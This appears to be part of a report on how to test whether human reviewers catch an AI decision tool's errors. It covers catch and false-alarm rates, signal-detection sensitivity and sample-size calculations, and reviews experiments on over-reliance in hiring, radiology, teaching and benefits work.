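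The position of the planted errors can affect the results. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites evidence that early good or bad experiences with an AI affect later reliance on it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), which studied an exercise meant to teach people an AI's strengths and weaknesses, warns that showing the weaknesses first may lead people to underestimate the AI and rely on it too little. If all the planted errors come at the start, reviewers may be wary for the rest of the session. If they all come at the end, tiredness and a long run of good advice may lower the catch rate. Testers should shuffle the cases separately for each reviewer, then compare the catch rates for early and late errors.

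### How much of the advice should be wrong

People adjust their reliance on a tool to the error rate they experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-making tasks. Those who saw more errors used it less. Conversely, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians worse at catching the failures that remain.

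Some experiments use far more wrong advice than most offices would tolerate. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people earned money by listing unusual uses for a paperclip, and an AI assistant offered them 20 suggestions. The researchers had secretly made ten of these impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and measured over-reliance by counting how many of the ten each person submitted. This design may be good enough for comparing two versions of an assistant, but it can't show how often people would accept errors from a tool that is wrong one time in 20, or how many impossible uses they would have thought of by themselves.

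Rare problems are also easier to miss even when no AI is involved. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. If reviewers respond to wrong advice in the same way, a test in which 20% of the advice is wrong will overstate the share of wrong advice they catch in an office where only 5% is wrong.

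A realistic share of errors requires a much larger test. At 5%, a reviewer who decides 40 cases sees only two errors. To collect 240 decisions on wrong advice, testers would need 4,800 decisions, compared with 1,200 at 20%. A reasonable compromise is to give most reviewers the higher share and a smaller group the realistic one, to get a rough idea of how far the catch rate falls when errors are rarer.

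Feedback can distort the results too. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people how they did on those. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images, where the share stayed at 20%. Testers who want to measure normal behaviour should therefore withhold the answers until the session ends.

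### Time pressure and random assignment

Reviewers should have as much time per case during the test as they have at work. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. If caseworkers normally have an hour for a file and the test gives them two, the catch rate will probably be higher than it would be at work.

Testers should randomly assign reviewers to use the tool or work unaided. If volunteers get the tool, they may be keener or more skilled than the others, and the comparison won't separate that difference from the tool's effect. Testers should also randomize which cases carry wrong advice. Otherwise they might put most of the errors in long files, and a low catch rate could simply mean that long files are harder. One way to randomize the errors is to prepare two versions of each case, one with a correct recommendation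 and one with a wrong one, and show each reviewer one version at random.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers reject or correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject. A test should measure both because, as Peh and colleagues point out, scoring only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious.

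In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommendation on 56.6% of the trials where it was wrong and 75.3% of those where it was right. Their catch rate was therefore 43.4% and their false-alarm rate 24.7%. They were only somewhat more likely to reject bad advice than good, although the catch rate alone might suggest that they were moderately alert.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

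d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. For the participants above, d′ is about 0.5. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) likewise treats AI oversight as a task of detecting bad outputs.

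A second quantity, the criterion, measures how much evidence a reviewer wants before rejecting the advice:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive value means that the reviewer tends to accept advice, and a negative value means that they tend to reject it. Suppose training raises a team's catch rate from 60% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%. Its d′ barely changes, from 1.53 to 1.52, because the team has become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Training seems to have had a worse effect in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. It left over-reliance about the same and made people reject more good advice, a harm that the catch rate alone would not have shown.

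With few planted errors, a reviewer may catch all of them or none, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate.

The most important measure depends on the reviewer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight that only has to detect errors from a more demanding kind, in which people must also trust the system when it is right. The aim of the second kind is for people and AI together to do better than either might alone. An office that wants this has to track its false-alarm rate as closely as its catch rate.

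### A worked example

Thirty reviewers in a benefits office each decide 40 cases by accepting or rejecting a tool's yes-or-no recommendation. Testers have made the recommendation wrong in eight of the 40 cases, so the reviewers make 240 decisions on wrong recommendations and 960 on correct ones. They accept 96 of the wrong recommendations and reject 96 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
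|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 96 / 240 | 40% |
| Catch rate | 144 / 240 | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 96 / 960 | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.25 + 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −½ (0.25 − 1.28) | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | (144 + 864) / 1,200 | 84% |
| Agreement with the tool | (96 + 864) / 1,200 | 80% |

The last row shows how the agreement rate, a common measure, can mislead. The tool was right in 80% of the cases and the reviewers agreed with it in 80%, but they still made 192 wrong decisions, half by accepting bad advice and half by rejecting good advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that report only accuracy and agreement, because neither measure shows whether a tool has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

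A comparable group without the tool makes the same mistake on 15% of the wrong-advice cases. The tool therefore accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points, or about 60 of the 96 accepted errors. The other 36 would probably have happened anyway. To judge whether the tool does more good than harm, the testers also need the unaided group's results on the other 960 decisions. If unaided reviewers got 20% of those wrong, the tool would have prevented about 96 mistakes on those decisions and caused about 60 on the wrong-advice cases.

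The next step is to apply the rates to live work, where perhaps 5% of the tool's advice is wrong. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 would be wrong and 950 correct. If reviewers behave as they did in the test, they accept 20 of the wrong ones (40% of 50) and override 95 of the correct ones (10% of 950). That makes 115 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the office had always followed the tool.

In the test, reviewers made 192 wrong decisions, fewer than the 240 that following every recommendation would have produced. The result differs from the projection for live work only because the share of wrong advice is different. At these rates, reviewers reduce the total number of mistakes only if the tool is wrong in more than about 14% of cases, so an office that reported only the test's 84% accuracy would reach the wrong conclusion about its live work. The projection is rough, because both rates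 would probably change in live work. Reviewers who rarely see an error are likely to reject less advice, both good and bad.

### How many reviewers a test needs

The figure of 40% comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. If all 240 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be:

±1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 240) = ±6.2 percentage points

But the decisions come in clusters of eight, one cluster for each reviewer. Someone who never opens the file will miss most of the errors, so their eighth result adds little to the first seven. The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

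design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of wrong-advice cases per reviewer and ρ is the intra-reviewer correlation, or how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, which widens the interval by a factor of √1.7, from about ±6 points to about ±8. The 240 decisions give about as much precision as 141 independent ones.

Recruiting more reviewers narrows the interval more than giving each reviewer more cases. Doubling the reviewers to 60 would narrow it to ±5.7 points, while doubling the wrong-advice cases to 16 per reviewer would narrow it only to ±6.9. With 30 reviewers, no number of extra cases could narrow it below about ±5.5. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and an office should estimate its own from a pilot.

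Clustering also widens the intervals for the other results. Each reviewer decides 32 cases with correct advice, so with the same correlation the design effect for the false-alarm rate is 4.1, and its interval doubles from about ±2 points to ±4. The projected 95 wrongful overrides could then range from about 60 to 130. If the unaided group also has 30 reviewers, the 25-point effect of the tool has a margin of about ±10. That is precise enough to show that the tool causes errors, but not to detect a modest improvement after training. Eight wrong recommendations per reviewer are also far too few to grade any one person.

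Results can cluster by case too. If all 30 reviewers see the same eight errors, one that is unusually hard to catch affects everyone's score. Peh and colleagues cite a long-standing finding from educational testing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. Testers should therefore prepare many more than eight errors and give each reviewer a different selection. This planning takes skill, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that empirical tests of oversight, unlike checklists, need substantial expertise in user studies.

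### When the tool is better than its reviewers

In the worked example, following the tool every time would leave 50 wrong decisions, while reviewing its advice leaves 115. A reader could object that accepting the advice is therefore rational, and that it seems unfair to call people over-reliant for doing so. This objection goes further than the earlier point that a sensible policy can fail on particular cases, because here the reviewers would make fewer wrong decisions if they followed the tool more often.

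In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Those people would have done much better by accepting more of the advice. Signal detection theory also supports some deference, because a reviewer who ignores the tool's output loses information. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person with an alarm system does best by accepting weaker evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alarm and requiring stronger evidence when it hasn't.

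But it doesn't follow that reviewers should accept everything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI:

γ = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is the one an ideal decision-maker would have, given the same information. A person over-relies if they rely more than that, and under-relies if they rely less.

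Suppose a reviewer's first opinion differs from the tool's on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 80 of them, nothing in the file contradicts the tool, and the tool is right in 76. In the other 20, a document contradicts the tool, and the tool is right in only four. Always following the tool gives 80 right decisions. Following it in the first 80 cases and rejecting it in the other 20 gives 76 + 16 = 92. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 80% rather than 100%, even though the tool is right four times as often as the reviewer when they disagree.

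A reviewer who accepts all 100 recommendations gets 12 fewer right than the ideal. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss, because it comes from following the tool too often. A reviewer who accepts 80 recommendations at random gets 68 right on average, 24 fewer than the ideal, even though 80 is the right number to accept. This is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. (To make different tests comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the ideal and the better of the tool or the person alone, which is 12 here.) The first reviewer needs persuading to reject some advice, and the second needs help recognising which advice to reject.

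The objection also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

β = (share of correct advice / share of wrong advice) × (harm of a wrongful override / harm of an accepted error)

A reviewer should reject a recommendation only if what they have seen is at least β times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If 5% of the advice is wrong, and accepting wrong advice does as much harm as rejecting right advice, β is 19. Reviewers with the worked example's sensitivity who applied this rule perfectly would accept about 44 of the 50 errors and wrongly override about three correct recommendations. That is about 47 mistakes, compared with 50 from always following the tool. So when the harms are equal, making these reviewers more or less suspicious can achieve very little. They would need better ways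 to check, such as page references in a summary or more time with the file.

If an accepted error does five times as much harm as a wrongful override, the reviewers are worth having, even though they make more than twice as many mistakes as always following the tool would. The harms might differ this much when an accepted error wrongly ends someone's income and a wrongful override only delays a payment. Always following the tool does 250 units of harm (50 × 5), while the reviewers in the test do 195 (20 × 5 + 95). Because the reviewers prevent 30 errors but make 95 wrongful overrides, they reduce total harm only if an accepted error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrongful override.

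The objection is strongest when reviewers have no information that the tool lacks and the two kinds of mistake do similar harm. In that case, a low catch rate is a reason to change the arrangement, not to blame the reviewers. But an office can't know whether these conditions hold until it has measured both the tool and its reviewers, and the conditions may change. Reviewers who accept everything because the tool was right 95% of the time last year will keep doing so if an update lowers that to 80%.

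## Experiments that give reviewers wrong recommendations

Experiments that give people wrong advice have produced very different results. In one study of hiring, people followed a biased AI about 90% of the time, and in another they mostly ignored it. To compare these results, a reader needs to know what share of the advice was wrong, who was in the comparison group and what the researchers counted as following the advice.

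### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. This is the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Each screen showed a table from a report and a suggested figure, which the participant accepted or marked as incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven had wrong suggestions.

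Participants caught 82% of errors in which the suggested figure did not match the table, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could detect only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company, even though every screen displayed those rules.

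Participants also rejected good suggestions because they lacked knowledge. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Nobody in this experiment worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

The size of an error matters as well as its kind. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They told the participants that the AI could be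 wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of the right answer, so about a quarter of the advice it covered was wrong. An expert caught an error by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the correct scores. Their sensitivity, d′, was therefore z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13. The table applies the same 10% false-alarm rate to errors of each size.

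| Size of planted error | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |
| All | 44% | 1.13 |

The experts missed 45% of four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, which turn a 5 into a 1 or a 1 into a 5. They might have done worse on a more typical set of errors, because the researchers discarded any that an expert could not have checked from the video alone. Beck and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with errors that required outside knowledge or an understanding of the rules.

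### Why experts who doubted the AI kept their own scores

The experts changed 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

Doing nothing was usually the right response in this experiment, because the experts had already recorded their own scores and could reject the AI's score by leaving theirs unchanged. An expert who gave a video 4 for pacing and disagreed with the AI's 1 had no reason to revise the 4. Of the 312 ratings that experts gave alongside planted errors, only about 11 moved towards the error.

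Some of this stability was probably inertia, since the experts also seldom revised their scores when the AI was right. But in many offices the tool's recommendation stands unless the reviewer overrides it, so inertia would let errors through even when the reviewer has doubts. A test for such an office should keep that default and record both the reviewer's doubts and the final decision.

### Effort and attitudes to AI

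Beck and colleagues varied three things at random, including whether participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The half who had to do this rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for other factors.

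The other two changes had no clear effect. One was whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The lack of a clear effect is some evidence against the idea that early errors make people wary for the rest of a session, although participants who didn't notice the errors had no reason to become wary. The other change was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, which may have been too small and too unlikely to matter.

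Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall.

An employer can't conclude from this experiment that sceptics make better reviewers. Sceptics also tended to reject more correct figures, and because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, anyone inclined to reject suggestions had an advantage. Suppose sceptics reject an extra 10% of wrong suggestions and an extra 10% of correct ones. In this experiment, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points (10 × 4/7 − 10 × 3/7). In an office where 5% of the advice is wrong, it would fall by 9 points (10 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.95).

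### Harsh and lenient mistakes

Most experiments with planted errors don't test whether people treat a mistake that hurts someone differently from one that helps them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. For some teachers the work deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and for others it deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

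The teachers then gave their own mark. One who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair mark.

| Mistake in the first mark | Average distance from fair mark: colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers were less willing to correct a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it, but the AI label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. The confidence interval for lenient marks includes the effect found for harsh ones, though a combined analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two situations.

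The "AI" label accounted for only part of the error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average, correcting only about half of the mistake. The study had no group that marked the work without seeing the 5, and some teachers may have been using their own standards. It therefore measures how much the word "AI" adds to people's deference, but cannot measure the full effect of seeing a wrong recommendation.

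Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below a human marker's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

Dong and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, with experts catching 51% of the scores that were too generous but only 40% of those that were too critical. If officials behave the same way, they would be most likely to miss errors that deny people something they are entitled to. Neither study involved officials, but a benefits agency could test this by planting equal numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals and reporting a separate catch rate for each.

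### Advice that matches what people already prefer

Reviewers may also follow a tool when it agrees with what they already believe and ignore it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. This matters for discrimination because a prejudiced reviewer would accept errors that fit the prejudice and reject advice that might have corrected it. The title of a 2023 paper by Selten and colleagues states that frontline officials trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment".

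*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on the sums or returned more of the money.

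The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals knew which AI they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In testing, the AI models had misclassified between 8% and 16% of applicants, but the researchers didn't set a fixed share of wrong advice for the experiment.

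The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They chose the applicant whom the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time. Each choice was between two applicants, so choosing at random would match the AI's preference 50% of the time. Summaries of the study describe this same result differently. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues say that people followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, while EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that they largely ignored it.

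A simple model gives an idea of how little influence this implies. Suppose a professional follows the AI in a share *s* of cases and otherwise agrees with it half the time by chance:

0.5 + 0.5*s* = 0.55, so *s* = 10%

The true figure may be lower still, because people and the AI sometimes preferred the same applicant for the same reasons, such as a good interview. But the AI's grades still shifted the professionals' choices after Gaudeul and colleagues accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

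That small effect still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared among those who had the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who had the generic AI. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants. A low rate of agreement with a biased tool therefore doesn't show that the tool is harmless.

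The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the summaries suggest. The abstract says that people tended to endorse suggestions that aligned with their discriminatory preferences. But someone who prefers male applicants would choose more men even without an AI, and so would agree more often with one that favours men. To demonstrate selective adherence, researchers must show that preferences affect choices more when people have advice than when they decide alone. Gaudeul and colleagues tested this and found that preferences mattered equally in all three groups. The professionals kept their biases when they had an AI, but there was no sign that they used its advice selectively to act on them.

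Reviewers may also follow discriminatory advice knowingly. The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even if those guidelines conflicted with their own idea of fairness. A test that counted only accepted recommendations would record decisions made out of loyalty to the employer as over-reliance.

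Another hiring experiment found much stronger agreement with the AI. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants showed little bias when they chose among job applicants without suggestions. When they saw suggestions from a simulated, severely biased AI, their choices followed it about 90% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap. One possible factor is that Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals what they valued in an applicant and showed them a table of their answers before they made any choices. This may have encouraged the professionals to stick to their own criteria.

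### Whether expertise helps

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence that experience helps, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

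| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, so in a test without wrong suggestions, experience would have appeared to make no difference. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those images wrong. The table compares results with correct and wrong suggestions but has none for radiologists working unaided, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of useful help.

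*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without advice. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their more qualified colleagues.

Qualified doctors with some training in AI can still be misled by wrong recommendations. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group correct suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the physicians with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because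 the comparison group had correct suggestions, this result also combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) seems at first to show a large benefit from military training. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

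The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These headline figures include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice roughly doubles both figures, and the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets were less likely to switch, probably in part because they were better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

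The two groups differed in other ways too. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets also knew more about AI, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than this sample of the public, but it can't show that their training was the reason.

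The cadets responded to information about the quality of the advice, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public switched about equally often in both situations. The descriptions were unrelated to the advice's accuracy in this experiment, although paying attention to such information is sensible in ordinary life.

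Expertise in one area may not help reviewers catch errors in another. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts, who had experience in teaching, had accepted the explanation. One reported lacking the knowledge to judge it.

Confidence with technology could even be a disadvantage. The AI label clearly reduced how much the Greek teachers corrected harsh marks if they were confident with technology (by 0.49 points) or had a master's degree or doctorate (by 0.44 points). It had little effect on teachers who were less confident with technology or had only a first degree. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of these estimates overlap, but the pattern fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors. Organisations should therefore choose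 reviewers who know the subject well enough to check the output, and shouldn't assume that enthusiasm for AI or a higher degree can replace that knowledge.

### Where people reject good advice

In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the larger problem, at least financially, was under-reliance. With either AI, most professionals would have earned significantly more by following it every time. Because they followed it so rarely, those with an AI earned no more than those without one. However, always following the generic AI would have meant acting on applicants' gender and nationality, which an employer could not lawfully do just because it paid better.

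Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They call this rejection algorithm aversion, and report it in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures appear much too high because of how the researchers counted.

The analysis was meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, but it seems to have included nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with that answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 trials, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The analysis includes 516.

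About half of those trials, or 258, would have had correct advice. In 229 of them the cadet did not switch, and the study counts each of these as a rejection. But many of these cadets had probably already given the right answer, so they had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice have a similar flaw, since a cadet whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer. Some cadets may well have under-relied on the AI, but these totals can't show how much.

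Dong and colleagues' experts also seldom moved towards the AI's correct scores, but they may have lost little accuracy by this. The AI's typical error was 0.85 points and the median expert's was 0.87, measured against the average of the experts' unaided scores with the highest and lowest removed. When a tool is only about as good as its reviewers, it is usually reasonable for them to keep their own answers. The experts' average error did fall from 0.87 to 0.73 points, measured against a different standard, after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. However, practice may explain some of this improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

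The table sets out the main differences between the experiments, including whether people had to give their own answer before they saw the advice.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Own answer first? | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers checking figures | 4 of 7 | Different task conditions, with no unaided group | No | Caught 31–82% of errors, depending on the kind |
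| Hiring and lending professionals | Not fixed | Professionals without AI | No | Agreed with the AI about 55% of the time, where chance is 50% |
| Experts rating videos | 26 of 106 | Correct AI scores | Yes | Caught 44% of errors, with 10% false alarms |
| Greek teachers | All | The same mark from a colleague | No | Corrected harsh marks less when an AI had given them |
| Cadets | Half | Young members of the public | Yes | Switched to about 8% of wrong answers, against 18% for the public |
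| Radiologists | 12 of 40 | The same radiologists with correct advice | No | Got 20–46% of images right when the advice was wrong |

People who had already given an answer rarely abandoned it for a wrong one, and the same was true in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed. Teachers and radiologists who saw the advice first deferred to it heavily. The hiring and lending professionals were an exception, since they also saw the advice before choosing but mostly ignored it. They had stated their preferences beforehand, which may have had a similar effect to giving an answer first.

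This pattern comes from comparing studies that used different tasks, so it is only suggestive. But it is another reason for testers to show the tool's output at the point where staff normally see it.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. The cadets received very little course credit, and the Greek teachers' marks affected no student. A caseworker who makes a mistake may face an appeal or a complaint, and someone else may lose their income. These pressures might make officials check more carefully, but they might also make them reluctant to override a recommendation, because a mistaken override can be harder to defend than a mistake made by following the recommendation.

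The tasks were also short. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and the cadets had a few seconds to look at an aircraft. Neither task resembles checking a summary against a 50-page transcript at the end of a long day, with more cases waiting. But officials can ask a colleague or request another document, which the participants could not do.

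Laboratory tasks often remove the main reason for having a reviewer, which is that a person may have information the tool lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to the same facts the professionals saw. In the interviews, professionals said they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation. Greek teachers likewise wrote that a fair mark may depend on illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home. An experiment that leaves out such information may underestimate how useful overrides can be. It also can't show how often people use personal circumstances as an excuse for favouritism.

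Nearly all the wrong advice in these studies was a definite answer, such as a figure, a score or a category, so the experiments tested commission errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design could not measure omission errors. A caseworker reading a summary that leaves out a second detention has no wrong statement to notice, so reviewers may catch fewer errors from tools that summarise documents than these studies suggest.

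Researchers can study people's real work, but this makes it harder to learn how they respond to wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in clinics, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot and others did not. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classification analysis could not reliably tell the assisted doctors' notes from the others, and the notes did not differ significantly in five areas, including history-taking and treatment planning.

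The researchers go too far in calling this compelling evidence that the doctors had not copied the chatbot. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, a doctor who copied them and a doctor who reasoned independently could write very similar notes. Because nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's output, the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

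## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

If reviewers miss a tool's errors in a test, the organisation can change the screen, the procedure or the training and then retest the reviewers. Researchers have tried many such remedies since 2021. Most make people follow the tool less often, which reduces over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites experiments in which remedies cut over-reliance without making people better at judging when to follow the AI. To decide whether a remedy is worthwhile, testers need to know reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm rate when using it, and how much time it adds to each case.

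*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 earlier studies of how people respond to AI output that may be false. All 18 examined whether people relied on the output, but only six examined whether they checked it and two whether they doubted it. Researchers therefore often know that a remedy changed people's decisions but not how it did so.

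### Explanations and sources

Reviewers may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool's recommendation is sound. In theory, explanations should help reviewers reject bad advice by showing them the bad reasons behind it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

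| Shown with the AI's answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Minutes spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
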